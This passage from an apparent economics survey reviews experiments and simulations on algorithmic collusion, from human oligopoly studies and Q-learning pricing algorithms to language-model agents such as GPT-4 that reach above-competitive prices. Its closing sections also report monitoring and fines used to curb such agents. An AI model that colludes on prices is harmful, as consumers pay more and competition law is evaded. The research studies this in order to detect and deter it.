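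| Periods | Two firms, mean total output | Two firms, collusion index | Four firms, mean total output | Four firms, collusion index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–50 | 74.5 | −0.51 | 116.2 | −1.25 |
| 1–400 | 69.5 | −0.21 | 102.2 | −0.78 |
| 401–800 | 59.0 | 0.42 | 91.0 | −0.40 |
| 801–1,200 | 58.6 | 0.45 | 89.0 | −0.33 |

The duopolies again drifted below Cournot output. Output also fell in the four-firm markets, but the decline stopped after about 600 periods with the total still above the Cournot level of 79.2 units. If firms had followed the win-continue, lose-reverse rule, total output would have moved toward 49.5 units in both cases.

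Few individual markets behaved like the average. Three of the six duopolies sustained monopoly output, and the other three settled near Cournot output. Three of the four-firm markets hovered near competitive output, while the other three reached Cournot output at least for a time. One of these came close to monopoly output around period 800 but returned to the Cournot level. Six markets of each size are too few to estimate precisely how often pairs collude, but the results suggest that stable collusion among four people is unlikely.

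Matching probably works less well in larger groups because the punishment arrives more slowly. Suppose four firms share the monopoly output of 60 units in the market with P = 120 − Q, and each matches the average output of the other three. If one firm expands by d units for one period and then returns to 15, it again loses d² overall. It gets the whole gain immediately, but only a third of the loss comes in the next period, and the rest follows gradually as its rivals cut their output back. Meanwhile, the rivals also reduce one another's profits, and any of them might mistake this for a new deviation.

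A more recent experiment varied the size of the group without changing the temptation to defect. Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2025), in *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas*, had 142 people in Düsseldorf play repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas in groups of two to nine. Participants chose between cooperating and defecting rather than setting outputs, could switch at any moment, and knew the payoffs. Each game lasted a minute on average and ended at random. The gain from defecting alone was the same in groups of every size, as was the gain from full cooperation. Under the standard theory of repeated games, cooperation should therefore have been equally easy to sustain in every group.

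Even so, people cooperated 57 per cent of the time in pairs and only 13 per cent of the time in groups of nine. Martínez-Martínez and Normann attribute the difference to uncertainty about what the others will do. If each of the others is as likely to cooperate as not, the chance that they all cooperate is 1 in 2 for someone in a pair and 1 in 256 for someone in a group of nine. Groups of two and three learned to cooperate more over the 21 games, while larger groups did not.

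In other sessions, participants could choose any level of cooperation between none and full. They cooperated much less than when they had only two choices, even though they could have built up trust in small steps. Firms that set output also choose from a continuous range, so being able to move in small steps may not make collusion easier for them. However, the game did not test the win-continue, lose-reverse rule, and participants knew all the payoffs, so they had little need for trial and error.

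### People against programmed rules

In the duopoly experiment by Dürsch and colleagues, 50 people played against computer programs for money in a laboratory in Bonn, and another 631 played on the internet for a place on a public high-score table. Players knew the demand curve, P = 109 − Q, and the cost of 1 per unit. They also knew that their rival was a program, but not which of five learning rules it followed. Each firm would earn 1,296 per round if both produced the Cournot output of 36 units, and 1,458 if both produced 27 units, half the monopoly output.

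The table shows average outputs against the trial-and-error program.

| Setting | Person's output | Program's output |
|---|---|---|
| Internet, all past rounds visible | 49.0 | 32.1 |
| Internet, only the last round visible | 45.9 | 31.7 |
| Laboratory, paid | 38.5 | 35.0 |

Since both sides sold at the same price and had the same costs, the side that produced more usually earned more. People earned more than the trial-and-error program in this way, but first-time players still made slightly less than the Cournot profit on average, because they got a larger share of a smaller total profit. Some people did much better, and 27 of the 100 most profitable games were against this program.

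The advantage was much smaller in the laboratory. Dürsch and colleagues ran further laboratory sessions in which participants received a fixed fee or nothing, and output across all five programs rose to about the internet level. They concluded that the difference came from paying people for their profits, not from the setting. The sessions that paid people for their profits, which show only mild exploitation, are therefore the better guide to what people do when profit matters to them.

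No participant colluded with the trial-and-error program, although in theory someone following the same rule could have. Participants had little reason to try, since a Stackelberg leader earns as much as a firm with an equal share of monopoly output.

How easily people could exploit a program depended on its rule. Against the program that chose its best reply to the person's last output, one participant repeated the outputs 108, 70, 54 and 42. The first was large enough to make the program stop producing, and the participant profited from the other three while the program's output recovered. The expected profit was 1,520 per round, within 2 of the best possible four-round cycle. Only the imitation program earned more on average than its human opponents, and it left both sides with low profits.

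Dürsch and colleagues also tested how well the five rules predicted the participants' own outputs. Trial and error came second, behind reinforcement learning, in which a player repeats choices that have paid well. Predicting that people would repeat their last output was less accurate than trial and error but more accurate than the other three rules. Trial and error predicts an output only four units away from the last one, so much of its accuracy may reflect how little people often change their output. On average, participants would have earned less in a round if they had followed trial and error for that round instead of making their own choice.

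People also produced more against programs than against other people. In the duopolies of *Two Are Few and Four Are Many*, participants produced 9 per cent less than Cournot output, whereas people playing against programs produced 33 per cent more than Cournot output, or 17 per cent more in the paid sessions. Dürsch and colleagues suggest that people may want to be fair to a human rival, or may expect one to retaliate. If so, some of the restraint in human duopolies does not come from trial and error, and pricing software might not show it.

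## How reinforcement-learning algorithms reach high prices

In simulations, pricing programs that pursue only their own profit have kept prices well above the one-shot equilibrium. Most of these programs use reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm tries actions, records what they earn and gradually chooses the more profitable ones more often. This is trial and error, like the win-continue, lose-reverse rule, but with a much larger memory. The algorithm can keep a separate estimate for every action in every situation, so it could in principle learn that its rival punishes price cuts. Economists disagree about how often high prices arise in this way.

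### How Q-learning works

Most of the studies use Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins proposed in 1989 for a single decision-maker in an unchanging environment. The algorithm keeps a table with a row for each state and a column for each action, such as a price or output that the firm could choose next. In a repeated market, the state is usually the prices or outputs that the firms chose last period. The entry Q(s, a) estimates the total discounted profit from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards.

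Suppose the algorithm takes action a in state s, earns a profit of π and reaches state s′. It then updates the entry:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)Q(s, a) + α[π + δ max Q(s′, a′)].

The maximum is the highest estimate in the new state across all actions a′. The learning rate α is the weight on the new evidence, and δ is the discount factor. All other entries stay the same.

For example, in a duopoly with P = 120 − Q and no costs, each firm can produce either 30 or 40 units. Firm 2 always copies firm 1's last output, and the discount factor δ is 0.95. If both have been producing 30 units, firm 1 can continue and earn 1,800 per period indefinitely, which is worth 36,000. If it produces 40 units once, it earns 2,000, but then earns only 1,500 when it returns to 30 and firm 2 produces 40. This is worth 35,915, so continuing to produce 30 is slightly better. But if firm 1 initially estimates the value of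 producing 40 units at 36,400 and its learning rate is 0.15, one trial lowers the estimate only to 36,327, and it takes 11 trials to fall below 36,000. This assumes that all of firm 1's other estimates are already correct.

If δ were zero, firm 1 would expand because 2,000 is more than 1,800. It would also expand if firm 2 produced 30 units regardless of what firm 1 did. A Q-learner with accurate estimates therefore restricts its output only if it values future profit and its rival responds to its choices.

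An algorithm that always took the action with the highest estimate might never discover a better one. Most studies therefore use ε-greedy exploration, in which the algorithm chooses at random with probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimate. The probability starts at 1 and shrinks over time. On one common schedule, the algorithm still chooses at random 67 per cent of the time after 100,000 periods and about 2 per cent of the time after a million.

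A single Q-learner that explores enough will find the best policy if its environment stays the same. That guarantee fails when two algorithms learn together, because each is part of the other's environment and keeps changing. Researchers therefore simulate the market and check what the algorithms have learned.

### From Cournot output to pricing

In *Q-learning agents in a Cournot oligopoly model*, Waltman and Kaymak (2008) had Q-learning firms choose from a fixed list of outputs. They compared three types of firm, including one with no memory of past outputs. Total output fell below the Cournot level. They concluded that Q-learning is one of the few models that can explain collusive behaviour without punishment or communication.

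Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, interpreted this result differently. They noted that output fell even further when firms were short-sighted, and so had no reason to hold back, or had no memory, and so could not punish a rival. They took this as a sign that the firms had failed to learn their best strategy.

In later Cournot simulations, reinforcement learning has led to low output in some cases but not others. In *Using Non-Stationary Bandits for Learning in Repeated Cournot Games with Non-Stationary Demand*, Taywade, Harrison and Goldsmith (2022) studied firms that saw only their own profits while demand kept changing. Output in many simulations was between the Cournot and monopoly levels. They report that Xu used Waltman and Kaymak's set-up with a continuous range of outputs and found that similar firms converged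 to Cournot output.

Calvano and colleagues simulated two firms that set prices simultaneously for similar but not identical products. Each algorithm could choose among 15 prices, from slightly below the one-shot equilibrium price to slightly above the monopoly price. It based each choice on both firms' last prices, which gave it 225 states and a table of 3,375 entries, one for each price in each state. A run ended when neither algorithm's highest-valued price had changed in any state for 100,000 periods.

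The firms' profits ended up between 70 and 90 per cent of the way from the one-shot equilibrium to the monopoly level, depending on the learning rate and how quickly exploration faded. In the case that Calvano and colleagues examined most closely, the figure was 85 per cent. These figures are the collusion index measured by profit. In a duopoly with straight-line demand, an index of 0.85 measured by profit corresponds to only 0.61 measured by output.

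With mid-range settings, the algorithms took 850,000 periods on average to settle. If they changed prices once an hour, that would take 97 years, though profits began to rise much earlier. The two firms ended up charging the same constant price in only 28 per cent of runs. In the others, they charged different prices or repeated a cycle of prices.

In *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion*, Klein (2018) simulated two firms that took turns setting prices for identical products. Buyers chose the cheaper seller, total demand at price p was 1 − p, and production cost nothing. The firms could choose among seven prices from 0 to 1, and each algorithm considered only its rival's current price, so its table had just 49 entries. When both firms charged the monopoly price of 0.5, each earned 0.125 per period. Klein's competitive benchmark was a cycle of mutual undercutting, in which each firm earned about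 0.061.

After 500,000 periods, 667 of 1,000 pairs had settled at a constant price with profits above that benchmark, and neither firm could have gained by changing its strategy. Of these pairs, 241 charged the monopoly price. Most of the remaining 333 pairs followed a cycle in which prices fell gradually until one firm raised its price sharply. When Klein allowed 25 prices, such cycles became typical and almost no pair reached an equilibrium, but average profits remained above the benchmark.

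Firms using the win-continue, lose-reverse rule returned to Cournot output when they moved in turn, because each compared its profit just before and just after its own move. Klein's algorithms also moved in turn, but their update formula included the profit they earned after the rival's next move, so they could learn that a price cut would provoke the rival to cut its price too.

### Forcing one algorithm to deviate

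To find out why prices stayed high, Calvano and colleagues took pairs of algorithms that had finished learning and forced one to cut its price for a single period. They chose the price that would earn it the most if its rival's price stayed the same. Both algorithms then followed the strategies they had learned.

After one firm was forced to cut its price, the rival also cut its price in the next period. When both had been charging 1.78, for instance, the rival cut its price to about 1.54, whatever the size of the forced cut. Both firms then gradually raised their prices, usually returning to the original level within five to seven periods. The forced cut was unprofitable in more than 95 per cent of cases. If it was small, both firms cut their prices further in the following period before raising them again. This further cut would be unlikely if prices were simply drifting back to their original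 level.

Two further checks support the view that the algorithms had learned to punish. When Calvano and colleagues lowered the discount factor to 0.35, the profit index fell to 0.16. Algorithms without memory also earned little more than one-shot profits, and much of the remaining gain could have come from the coarse list of prices. Klein likewise found that when he forced a price cut on pairs that had settled at the monopoly price, a short price war followed, and the deviating firm lost more than it had gained.

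There is less evidence that the threats were credible, meaning that a firm would profit from carrying them out. In about half the runs of Calvano and colleagues' main case, each algorithm played a best reply to the other along the path prices actually followed. The algorithms very rarely played best replies in every other state as well, which is unsurprising because they had visited many of those states only by chance. Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, found no credible threats among the trained pairs they examined. A short price war may still deter a deviation even if the firm that starts it would do better to ignore the price cut. But Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that some algorithms retaliate and yet leave their rivals with a profitable deviation.

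### Retaliation by a firm that cannot see its rival

The win-continue, lose-reverse rule shows how the test can mislead. Suppose both firms in the duopoly have just cut output from 31 to 30 units and would next cut to 29. An experimenter forces firm 1 to produce 31 units instead. Total output remains 60, so firm 1 earns 1,860 and firm 2 earns 1,740. Firm 2 expands its output in the next period.

Firm 2 expanded because its profit fell after it cut output. The expansion resembles retaliation, but firm 2 has not observed its rival. It would also have expanded if firm 1 had followed the rule, since both firms would then have earned 1,798 at 29 units each and reversed. To identify a response to the deviation, one must therefore compare what firm 2 did with what it would have done without the deviation.

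Repeating the deviation at different moments also helps. Suppose both firms are producing 30 units, and firm 1 jumps to 35 just as firm 2 takes its next step.

| Firm 2's step | Price | Firm 1 profit | Firm 2 profit | Firm 2's next move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Down to 29 | 56 | 1,960 | 1,624 | expands |
| Up to 31 | 54 | 1,890 | 1,674 | cuts |

The same deviation leads firm 2 to raise output in one case and cut it in the other. A firm carrying out a threat would have raised output in both. Firm 1 can also profit from deviating, as an earlier example showed.

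Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, switches off learning before forcing a deviation, as another safeguard. The rival can then respond only if its strategy already depends on the other firm's price. This check has no equivalent for the win-continue, lose-reverse rule, because a firm that stopped adjusting to its results would no longer be following the rule.

### Estimates that rise and fall together

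Banchio and Mantegazza's explanation, spontaneous coupling, does not require memory. An example shows how the value estimates of two independent learners can begin to move together. Two firms choose between producing 30 and 40 units, consider only current profit and average the old estimate with the latest profit. Both start with estimates of 1,700 for 30 units and 1,900 for 40. They always choose the output with the higher estimate, except that firm 1 tries 40 units as an experiment in period 6.

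| Period | Firm 1 output | Firm 2 output | Firm 1's new estimates (30 / 40 units) | Firm 2's new estimates (30 / 40 units) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 40 | 1,700 / 1,750 | 1,700 / 1,750 |
| 2 | 40 | 40 | 1,700 / 1,675 | 1,700 / 1,675 |
| 3 | 30 | 30 | 1,750 / 1,675 | 1,750 / 1,675 |
| 5 | 30 | 30 | 1,788 / 1,675 | 1,788 / 1,675 |
| 6 | 40 | 30 | 1,788 / 1,838 | 1,644 / 1,675 |
| 7 | 40 | 40 | 1,788 / 1,719 | 1,644 / 1,638 |
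| 8 | 30 | 30 | 1,794 / 1,719 | 1,722 / 1,638 |

Both firms stop producing 40 units in period 3 because each earned only 1,600 when both produced that amount. While they produce 30, neither updates its estimate for 40, so neither learns that it could earn 2,000 by expanding alone. As with correlated probes, each firm learns about an output mostly from periods in which its rival chose the same output.

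After its experiment, firm 1 continues to produce 40 units. Firm 2 earned only 1,500 in period 6, so it switches to 40 as well. Firm 1 then earns 1,600 and returns to 30, and firm 2 happens to return at the same time. To an observer, this would look like a deviation, one period of punishment and then forgiveness. Firm 1 earns a total of 3,600 in periods 6 and 7, the same as it would have earned without deviating. With other starting estimates, the firms could take longer to return or return at different times.

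If both firms had stopped learning in period 5, firm 2 would have kept producing 30 units whatever firm 1 did. Frick's safeguard therefore distinguishes coupling from a learned punishment. The memoryless algorithms of Calvano and colleagues earned low profits, which suggests that coupling contributed little to the final prices in their market. Coupling could still help algorithms with memory to reach high prices before they have learned to punish price cuts.

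### Too little exploration, or the wrong kind

Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin offered a third explanation, that the algorithms explore too little. They studied Q-learners in a setting modelled on energy markets, where firms could also build up and sell an inventory. An algorithm that has seldom tried undercutting its rival may underestimate what it would earn by doing so, and therefore keep its price high by mistake.

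In Calvano and colleagues' simulations, profits tended to be highest when exploration was extensive and the learning rate was low, although they eventually fell if either was taken too far. This suggests that insufficient exploration was not the main cause of high prices, since more exploration should then have lowered them. With little exploration, the algorithms often failed to reach an equilibrium. With enough exploration to visit each entry about 20 times by chance, they reached one in about half the runs, and the average loss from imperfect play was only 0.2 per cent. Runs that ended in equilibrium also had slightly higher profits. Insufficient exploration is a more plausible explanation when algorithms have no memory, because restraint cannot then be a best reply.

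How algorithms explore also affects whether they reach high prices. Suppose two identical algorithms start with the same inflated estimate for every action and never choose at random. Each tries the action with the highest estimate, earns less than predicted, lowers that estimate and moves on to the next action, a process called mechanical exploration. If both firms try 30 and 40 units in the same order, each learns what it earns when both produce 30 and when both produce 40, but not what it would earn by producing 40 while the other produces 30.

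According to a later paper by Calvano and colleagues, John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes obtained different results because their algorithms explored mechanically, while those in earlier studies explored at random. Calvano and his co-authors maintain that random exploration leads to genuine collusion, in which punishment sustains the high prices.

Asker and his co-authors also studied algorithms that update the estimate for every price in each period by calculating what each price would have earned. Frick reports that these algorithms learn much faster but typically end up at the one-shot equilibrium. Similarly, in Huck, Leutgeb and Oprea's experiment, people who saw what their other choices would have earned cooperated less.

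### When the rival changes

Firms would probably train pricing algorithms in simulations before using them, so an algorithm might meet a rival it had not trained with. When Calvano and colleagues paired algorithms from different runs and stopped them from exploring, the profit index fell from 0.85 to about 0.20. The index then rose as the algorithms adapted. They settled in less than a tenth of the original time, with slightly lower profits than before.

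Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2021), in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, also found that collusion broke down when algorithms faced new partners, and did not recover if the algorithms stopped updating their strategies. The researchers attribute this to overfitting, because each algorithm had learned to respond to the particular habits of its training partner. When the researchers let each algorithm consider only its own last price, high prices survived the change of partner in some markets. Such an algorithm cannot tell whether its rival has undercut it, so threats cannot explain those high prices.

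Luo and colleagues let sellers choose which kind of trained strategy to use and how quickly to update it. With equal costs, Q-learners had at least one equilibrium that led to collusion, though collusion weakened when they interacted for less time. Unequal costs reduced collusion substantially. In Calvano and colleagues' simulations, a large cost difference lowered the profit index only from 0.85 to 0.71. Luo and colleagues attribute the contrast to letting sellers choose their strategies, since Calvano and colleagues' firms did not choose in this way.

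### What longer recall adds

Two papers from October 2026 bear on memory and on speed. Wang and Wu (2026), in *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion*, proved results about memory for firms in a repeated Cournot market. Each firm sees a noisy record of everyone's outputs and remembers the last L periods. The firms do not use Q-learning. They follow a procedure with four steps:

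1. A firm forms a belief about how its rivals respond to each possible record, and adopts a strategy that is close to a best reply.
2. It keeps that strategy fixed for a long stretch while it collects observations.
3. It sometimes tests its belief against those observations and, if the test rejects the belief, draws a new one at random.
4. If the belief passes, the firm usually keeps it but occasionally draws a new one anyway. The more profit it expects, the less often it does so.

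The firm that expects the least profit is the most likely to upset an arrangement. If all firms explore in the same way, and random draws and testing errors become very rare, the firms spend almost all their time in approximate equilibria that make the lowest expected profit among them as high as possible. Producing Cournot output in every period is also an equilibrium, but the firms seldom stay there if another equilibrium gives the least profitable firm a higher expected profit.

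Longer recall cannot lower this minimum, because firms can ignore the oldest periods they remember and keep any arrangement that works with a shorter memory. The result applies exactly to expected profits and approximately to actual profits. Wang and Wu also show that when firms have long enough recall, are patient and observe accurately, every long-run outcome gives even the least profitable firm more than the Cournot benchmark. With identical firms, profits can come arbitrarily close to the monopoly level.

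The proof uses a simple punishment. Firms restrict output until the record indicates a deviation, then produce Cournot output for a fixed number of periods before restricting output again. In the duopoly with P = 120 − Q, the best deviation raises a firm's profit by 225 and each period of Cournot output costs it 200, so two periods of punishment are enough if firms value future profit highly. If ten firms share the monopoly output, the gain is 729 and each period of punishment costs 241, so they need four periods. Firms must remember at least as many periods as the punishment lasts, but other schemes need less memory. Matching the rival's last output deters deviations with a memory of one period, the same length of memory that Calvano and colleagues' algorithms had.

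A longer memory makes learning harder for a Q-learner. If Calvano and colleagues' duopolists remembered two periods instead of one, each firm's table would grow from 3,375 entries to 759,375. Klein found that letting an algorithm also consider its own last price raised average profits moderately, but it learned more slowly and reached an equilibrium less often. Wang and Wu's procedure also becomes harder to carry out with a longer memory, because the number of possible records grows. It also requires firms to know enough about the market to calculate their best replies, and to begin and restart each stretch of observation together. The theorem shows which outcomes last, but gives little indication of how soon an actual pricing algorithm would reach them.

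### Algorithms that use the ordering of prices

Q-learning treats prices as unrelated labels, so finding that a price of 1.60 is profitable does not change its estimate for 1.61. Calvano and colleagues conjectured that algorithms able to use the relationships between prices would learn faster, and Frick tested this with the soft actor-critic algorithm. One neural network estimates the value of any price after any pair of previous prices, and another chooses the price. Each observation also changes the estimates for nearby prices. The algorithm can explore less where it has found a clearly better price and more where its estimates are poor.

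In the kind of duopoly that Calvano and colleagues used, the algorithms could reach a collusive outcome within 50,000 periods, compared with about a million for Q-learning. If prices changed once an hour, this would take about six years instead of more than a century.

The speed came with much weaker collusion. Across 100 runs, the profit index averaged about 0.30 and ranged from 0.10 to 0.60. Two firms that chose prices at random would have reached 0.40, because most of the permitted prices were above the one-shot level.

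In 36 per cent of tests, a forced one-period deviation was unprofitable. That share alone is poor evidence of punishment, because it was 41 per cent after only 10,000 periods, when prices were still close to the one-shot equilibrium. Near that equilibrium, a firm gains almost nothing by deviating even if its rival does not respond. The price paths are more informative. After the unprofitable deviations, the rival cut its price and both firms then gradually raised theirs. But Frick selected these cases because the deviation had lost money, so a price cut is to be expected. Most of the other deviations raised profit by only a few hundredths of a per cent.

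Frick also tried another method, proximal policy optimisation, which reached a profit index above 0.80 in about 5,000 periods, the fastest rise to high prices in the study. The algorithm charged high prices whatever its rival did. It never punished undercutting, and a rival could have profited by undercutting it.

### Output adjusters and Q-learners compared

The table compares the win-continue, lose-reverse rule with Q-learning as Calvano and colleagues simulated it.

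| | Win-continue, lose-reverse rule | Q-learning with memory |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Own output and profit | Own profit and all firms' prices |
| Memory | Four numbers | 3,375 estimates in a duopoly with 15 prices |
| Speed | 10 periods from Cournot to monopoly output in the worked example | About 400,000 to several million periods |
| More firms | Total output still tends to the monopoly level, but more error-free runs get stuck | Profit index of 0.85 with two firms, 0.64 with three and 0.56 with four |
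| Response to a deviation | Depends on the direction of the firm's own last move | Price cut, then a gradual return |

The rule is fast because it uses the ordering of outputs, moving only to a neighbouring one, and keeps no estimates for outputs it has left. The speeds are not strictly comparable, because the ten periods assume that both firms start at the same output and move in the same direction. In Martin's simulations, which began at random outputs and used small steps, the firms took 1,200 to 1,500 periods, but Q-learning was still hundreds of times slower.

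A firm following the rule remembers four numbers however many rivals it has, but a Q-learner's table grows to about 50,000 entries with three firms and more than 750,000 with four. Part of the fall in profits as firms are added therefore comes from poorer learning. When Calvano and colleagues let three firms explore more, the index rose from 0.64 to almost 0.75. Four Q-learners still colluded more than groups of four people usually do in the laboratory, but in the turn-taking duopoly, Klein's algorithms did no better than human participants in an earlier experiment.

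The effects of random disturbances are harder to compare. Independent price changes of up to 1 per cent were enough to move output adjusters to the Cournot level, while disturbances common to both firms had much less effect. Calvano and colleagues found that random shifts in overall demand, which also affected both firms at once, lowered the profit index only to between 0.70 and 0.80. They had not yet tested lasting shocks to a single firm's costs or demand. Such shocks would make it hard for a rival to tell a deviation from a justified price cut.

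The win-continue, lose-reverse rule and Q-learning differ most in how much a better-informed rival could gain. In the duopoly, such a rival could earn an average of 3,018 per period against a firm that follows the rule, compared with 1,800 from an equal share of monopoly profit. Once Calvano and colleagues' Q-learners had settled, a perfect reply would have raised a firm's profit by only about 0.2 per cent on average. Calvano and colleagues leave open whether a rival could exploit the algorithms while they are still learning. Frick reports Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel's argument that a rational firm would do so if it could, and might then have no reason to use Q-learning itself.

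## Language-model agents that set output or price

A firm can also leave its pricing to a large language model such as GPT-4, a program trained on vast amounts of text to follow written instructions. A language model can set a price or output from the first period without training in the firm's own market, whereas Q-learning algorithms need hundreds of thousands of periods of practice before their prices settle.

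### How an agent reaches a decision

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, devised a procedure that later studies have largely copied. In every period, each firm's software sends the model a new text containing:

1. the firm's instructions, chiefly to maximise its long-run profit
2. its unit cost and an upper limit on its price
3. both firms' prices and its own sales and profit over the last 100 periods
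4. the plans and insights that the model wrote in the previous period.

The model comments on the data, writes new plans and insights, and chooses a price. Its parameters don't change, so it can carry over what it learns about the market only through the record and its notes. When GPT-4 priced for a monopolist, it found the monopoly price in all 12 trials with notes, but in only 6 of 12 when the researchers erased the notes after each period.

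Unlike a firm that follows the win-continue, lose-reverse rule, a language model can respond to the same record with different prices. It also starts with knowledge of business. When Fish and colleagues asked GPT-4 agents, before showing them any data, whether charging less than a competitor typically sells more, the agents answered "yes" in every trial. An agent can also reason about how its rival might respond. Because it sees the rival's past prices, it has the information to separate their effect on its sales from the effect of its own prices, although it may not do so.

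### Two GPT-4 agents and a change of wording

Fish and colleagues put two GPT-4 agents in the duopoly that Calvano and colleagues had built for Q-learners, where the one-shot equilibrium price is 1.47 and the monopoly price is 1.92. Fish and colleagues ran the market 42 times for 300 periods each, 21 times with each of two sets of instructions. Both sets told the agents to explore many pricing strategies. One also told them not to take actions that undermine profitability. The other allowed risky experiments and reminded the agents that pricing below a competitor usually increases sales.

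Prices ended above the one-shot equilibrium under either instruction. With the reminder about undercutting, they averaged 1.69 over the last 50 periods, about halfway between the one-shot equilibrium and the monopoly price. With the reminder about profitability, prices were substantially higher, sometimes above the monopoly price, and profits were close to the maximum. When the two agents had different instructions, the one with the undercutting reminder charged less and earned more.

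Fish and colleagues also told agents to prefer earlier profit to later profit, which in theory makes collusion harder to sustain. The average price hardly changed, and the agents' plans mentioned price wars more often. The wording of instructions also affected profits in auctions. Agents earned 11.5 per cent of the item's value on average when reminded that lower bids bring higher profits if they win, and 0.6 per cent when reminded that higher bids win more often.

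In February 2026, the researchers repeated the pricing experiment with GPT-5.2, then OpenAI's flagship model, using the profitability reminder. The average price of 1.79 gives a collusion index of 0.71, but the index measured by profit was only 0.43. If both firms had charged 1.79 in every run, the profit index would have been 0.89. Some runs must therefore have had very high or very unequal prices, which are less profitable ways to collude.

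### Whether fear of price wars keeps prices up

Fish and colleagues divided the GPT-4 agents' plans into 88,419 sentences. Only 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. Agents with the profitability reminder charged the higher prices and wrote about 60 per cent of these 221 sentences.

To test whether such thoughts affect prices, the researchers reran the agent's decisions from periods 2 to 13 after deleting its notes and inserting a single sentence. The agent charged an average of 0.039 more than it had originally when the sentence was about avoiding a price war, and 0.038 less when it was about undercutting. Deleting the notes alone could have changed prices, but the researchers did this in both tests, so the difference of 0.077 comes from the sentences. This is good evidence that concern about price wars raises prices. The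 effect is modest compared with the gap of 0.45 between the equilibrium and monopoly prices, though a concern that recurs in every period could have a larger effect than one inserted sentence.

After period 100, an agent with the profitability reminder lowered its price by about 0.10 for each 1.00 that its rival had cut in the previous period, and about half of that reduction carried over to the next period. Fish and colleagues consider this consistent with reward and punishment, but the response is too weak to deter undercutting. In this market, a firm charging 1.92 would gain about 7.2 by undercutting for one period and then lose about 2.6 in total from the rival's response. The estimate averages over price changes that the agents chose themselves, so they might have responded more strongly to a large forced cut.

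### Markets with different models

Competing firms may buy their pricing software from different suppliers. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) studied four-firm markets with four models: Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek Flash. These were the providers' cheapest models, with reasoning off or at its minimum, so stronger models may behave differently. The one-shot equilibrium price was 1.33 and the monopoly price was 2.05. Lee ran each combination 20 times for 200 periods. The table shows averages over the last 50 periods for eight of the eleven combinations.

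| Firms in the market | Index measured by profit | Average price | Runs that settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 | 19 |
| Four Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 | 19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 | 14 |
| Four GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 | 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 0.73 | 1.82 | 14 |
| Two Claude, two GPT | −0.04 | 1.55 | 3 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 1.41 | 5 |

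The figure for four GPT firms is negative because their prices drifted so far above the monopoly level that many customers stopped buying, not because the firms competed.

The profit index averaged 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in markets with a single model, a difference that was not statistically significant. Lee argues that the effect of mixing models depends on which ones are present. Gemini always opened at 3.00, higher than any other model's average, and markets containing it tended to settle at higher prices. The comparisons for individual mixtures are weak evidence, because most of the seven are not statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. The effect of GPT on stability is much clearer, since only 11 of 100 runs with GPT firms settled, compared with 102 of 120 without them.

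Gemini firms earned less than the Claude or DeepSeek firms they shared a market with, though more than GPT firms. In markets shared with DeepSeek, they charged 1.85 on average, while the DeepSeek firms charged 1.79 and took more customers. After period 30, when a rival newly undercut them, Gemini firms cut their own prices in the next period only 22 per cent of the time, and Claude firms only 18 per cent. Retaliation therefore seems unlikely to explain why their prices stayed high.

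The models' written plans and insights also do not support fear of price wars as a general explanation. DeepSeek mentioned price wars in 53 per cent of its decisions but charged fairly low prices in its own markets, while Claude mentioned them in only 4 per cent and earned the highest profits of any model on its own. Many of DeepSeek's mentions may concern price wars already under way. Fish and colleagues' test shows that fear of price wars affected GPT-4, but this fear need not explain other models' behaviour.

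### Software that rewrites the instructions

Some developers now use one language model to improve the instructions given to another. Tian (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents*, applied this method to duopolies. Both agents started with no extra strategic advice. After each round of simulated markets, another model read the complete records and rewrote the advice that both agents shared. Tian instructed this model to keep the advice general and not to use it to pass secret information.

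After three rounds, prices were steadier and each firm's profit was closer to its monopoly level. The agents had divided the gains more evenly, but total profit had not changed significantly. The improvement in individual profits was statistically significant in the third round (p = 0.03), but would not be after correcting for testing all three rounds. The advice included keeping a stable relative discount and avoiding equal prices, and agents that used it behaved similarly in markets on which the software had not practised.

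These agents were less independent than those of Fish and colleagues. A single adviser saw both firms' private records and gave both the same guidance, so the experiment is more like two competitors using the same consultant than two firms each improving their own software.

### A written ban compared with fines

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, tested whether instructions that ban collusion can prevent high prices in Cournot markets where two firms produced the same two goods. They used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in same-model and mixed pairs, and ran 90 markets under each of three arrangements. In the first, the firms faced no rules, and in the second, their instructions included a written ban on collusion and market division.

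The third arrangement added enforcement. The rules were public, and a program checked the market record for warning signs such as firms changing output in the same direction or each specialising in one good. Violations led first to a warning, then to fines of 35, 75 or 100 per cent of the period's profit, and finally to temporary suspension. Firms could earn relief by returning to acceptable behaviour. The sanctions are meant to deter collusion by making the expected penalty at least as large as the extra profit.

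| | No rules | Written ban | Rules with sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion grade, from 0 to 4 | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Share of runs with the severe grade | 50% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The ban alone made little difference, and GPT-5 Mini pairs received worse grades with it than without it. Sanctions lowered the average grade for all six pairs of models through frequent enforcement. There were 427 fines and 12 suspensions, and 81 of the 90 markets received at least one warning or penalty.

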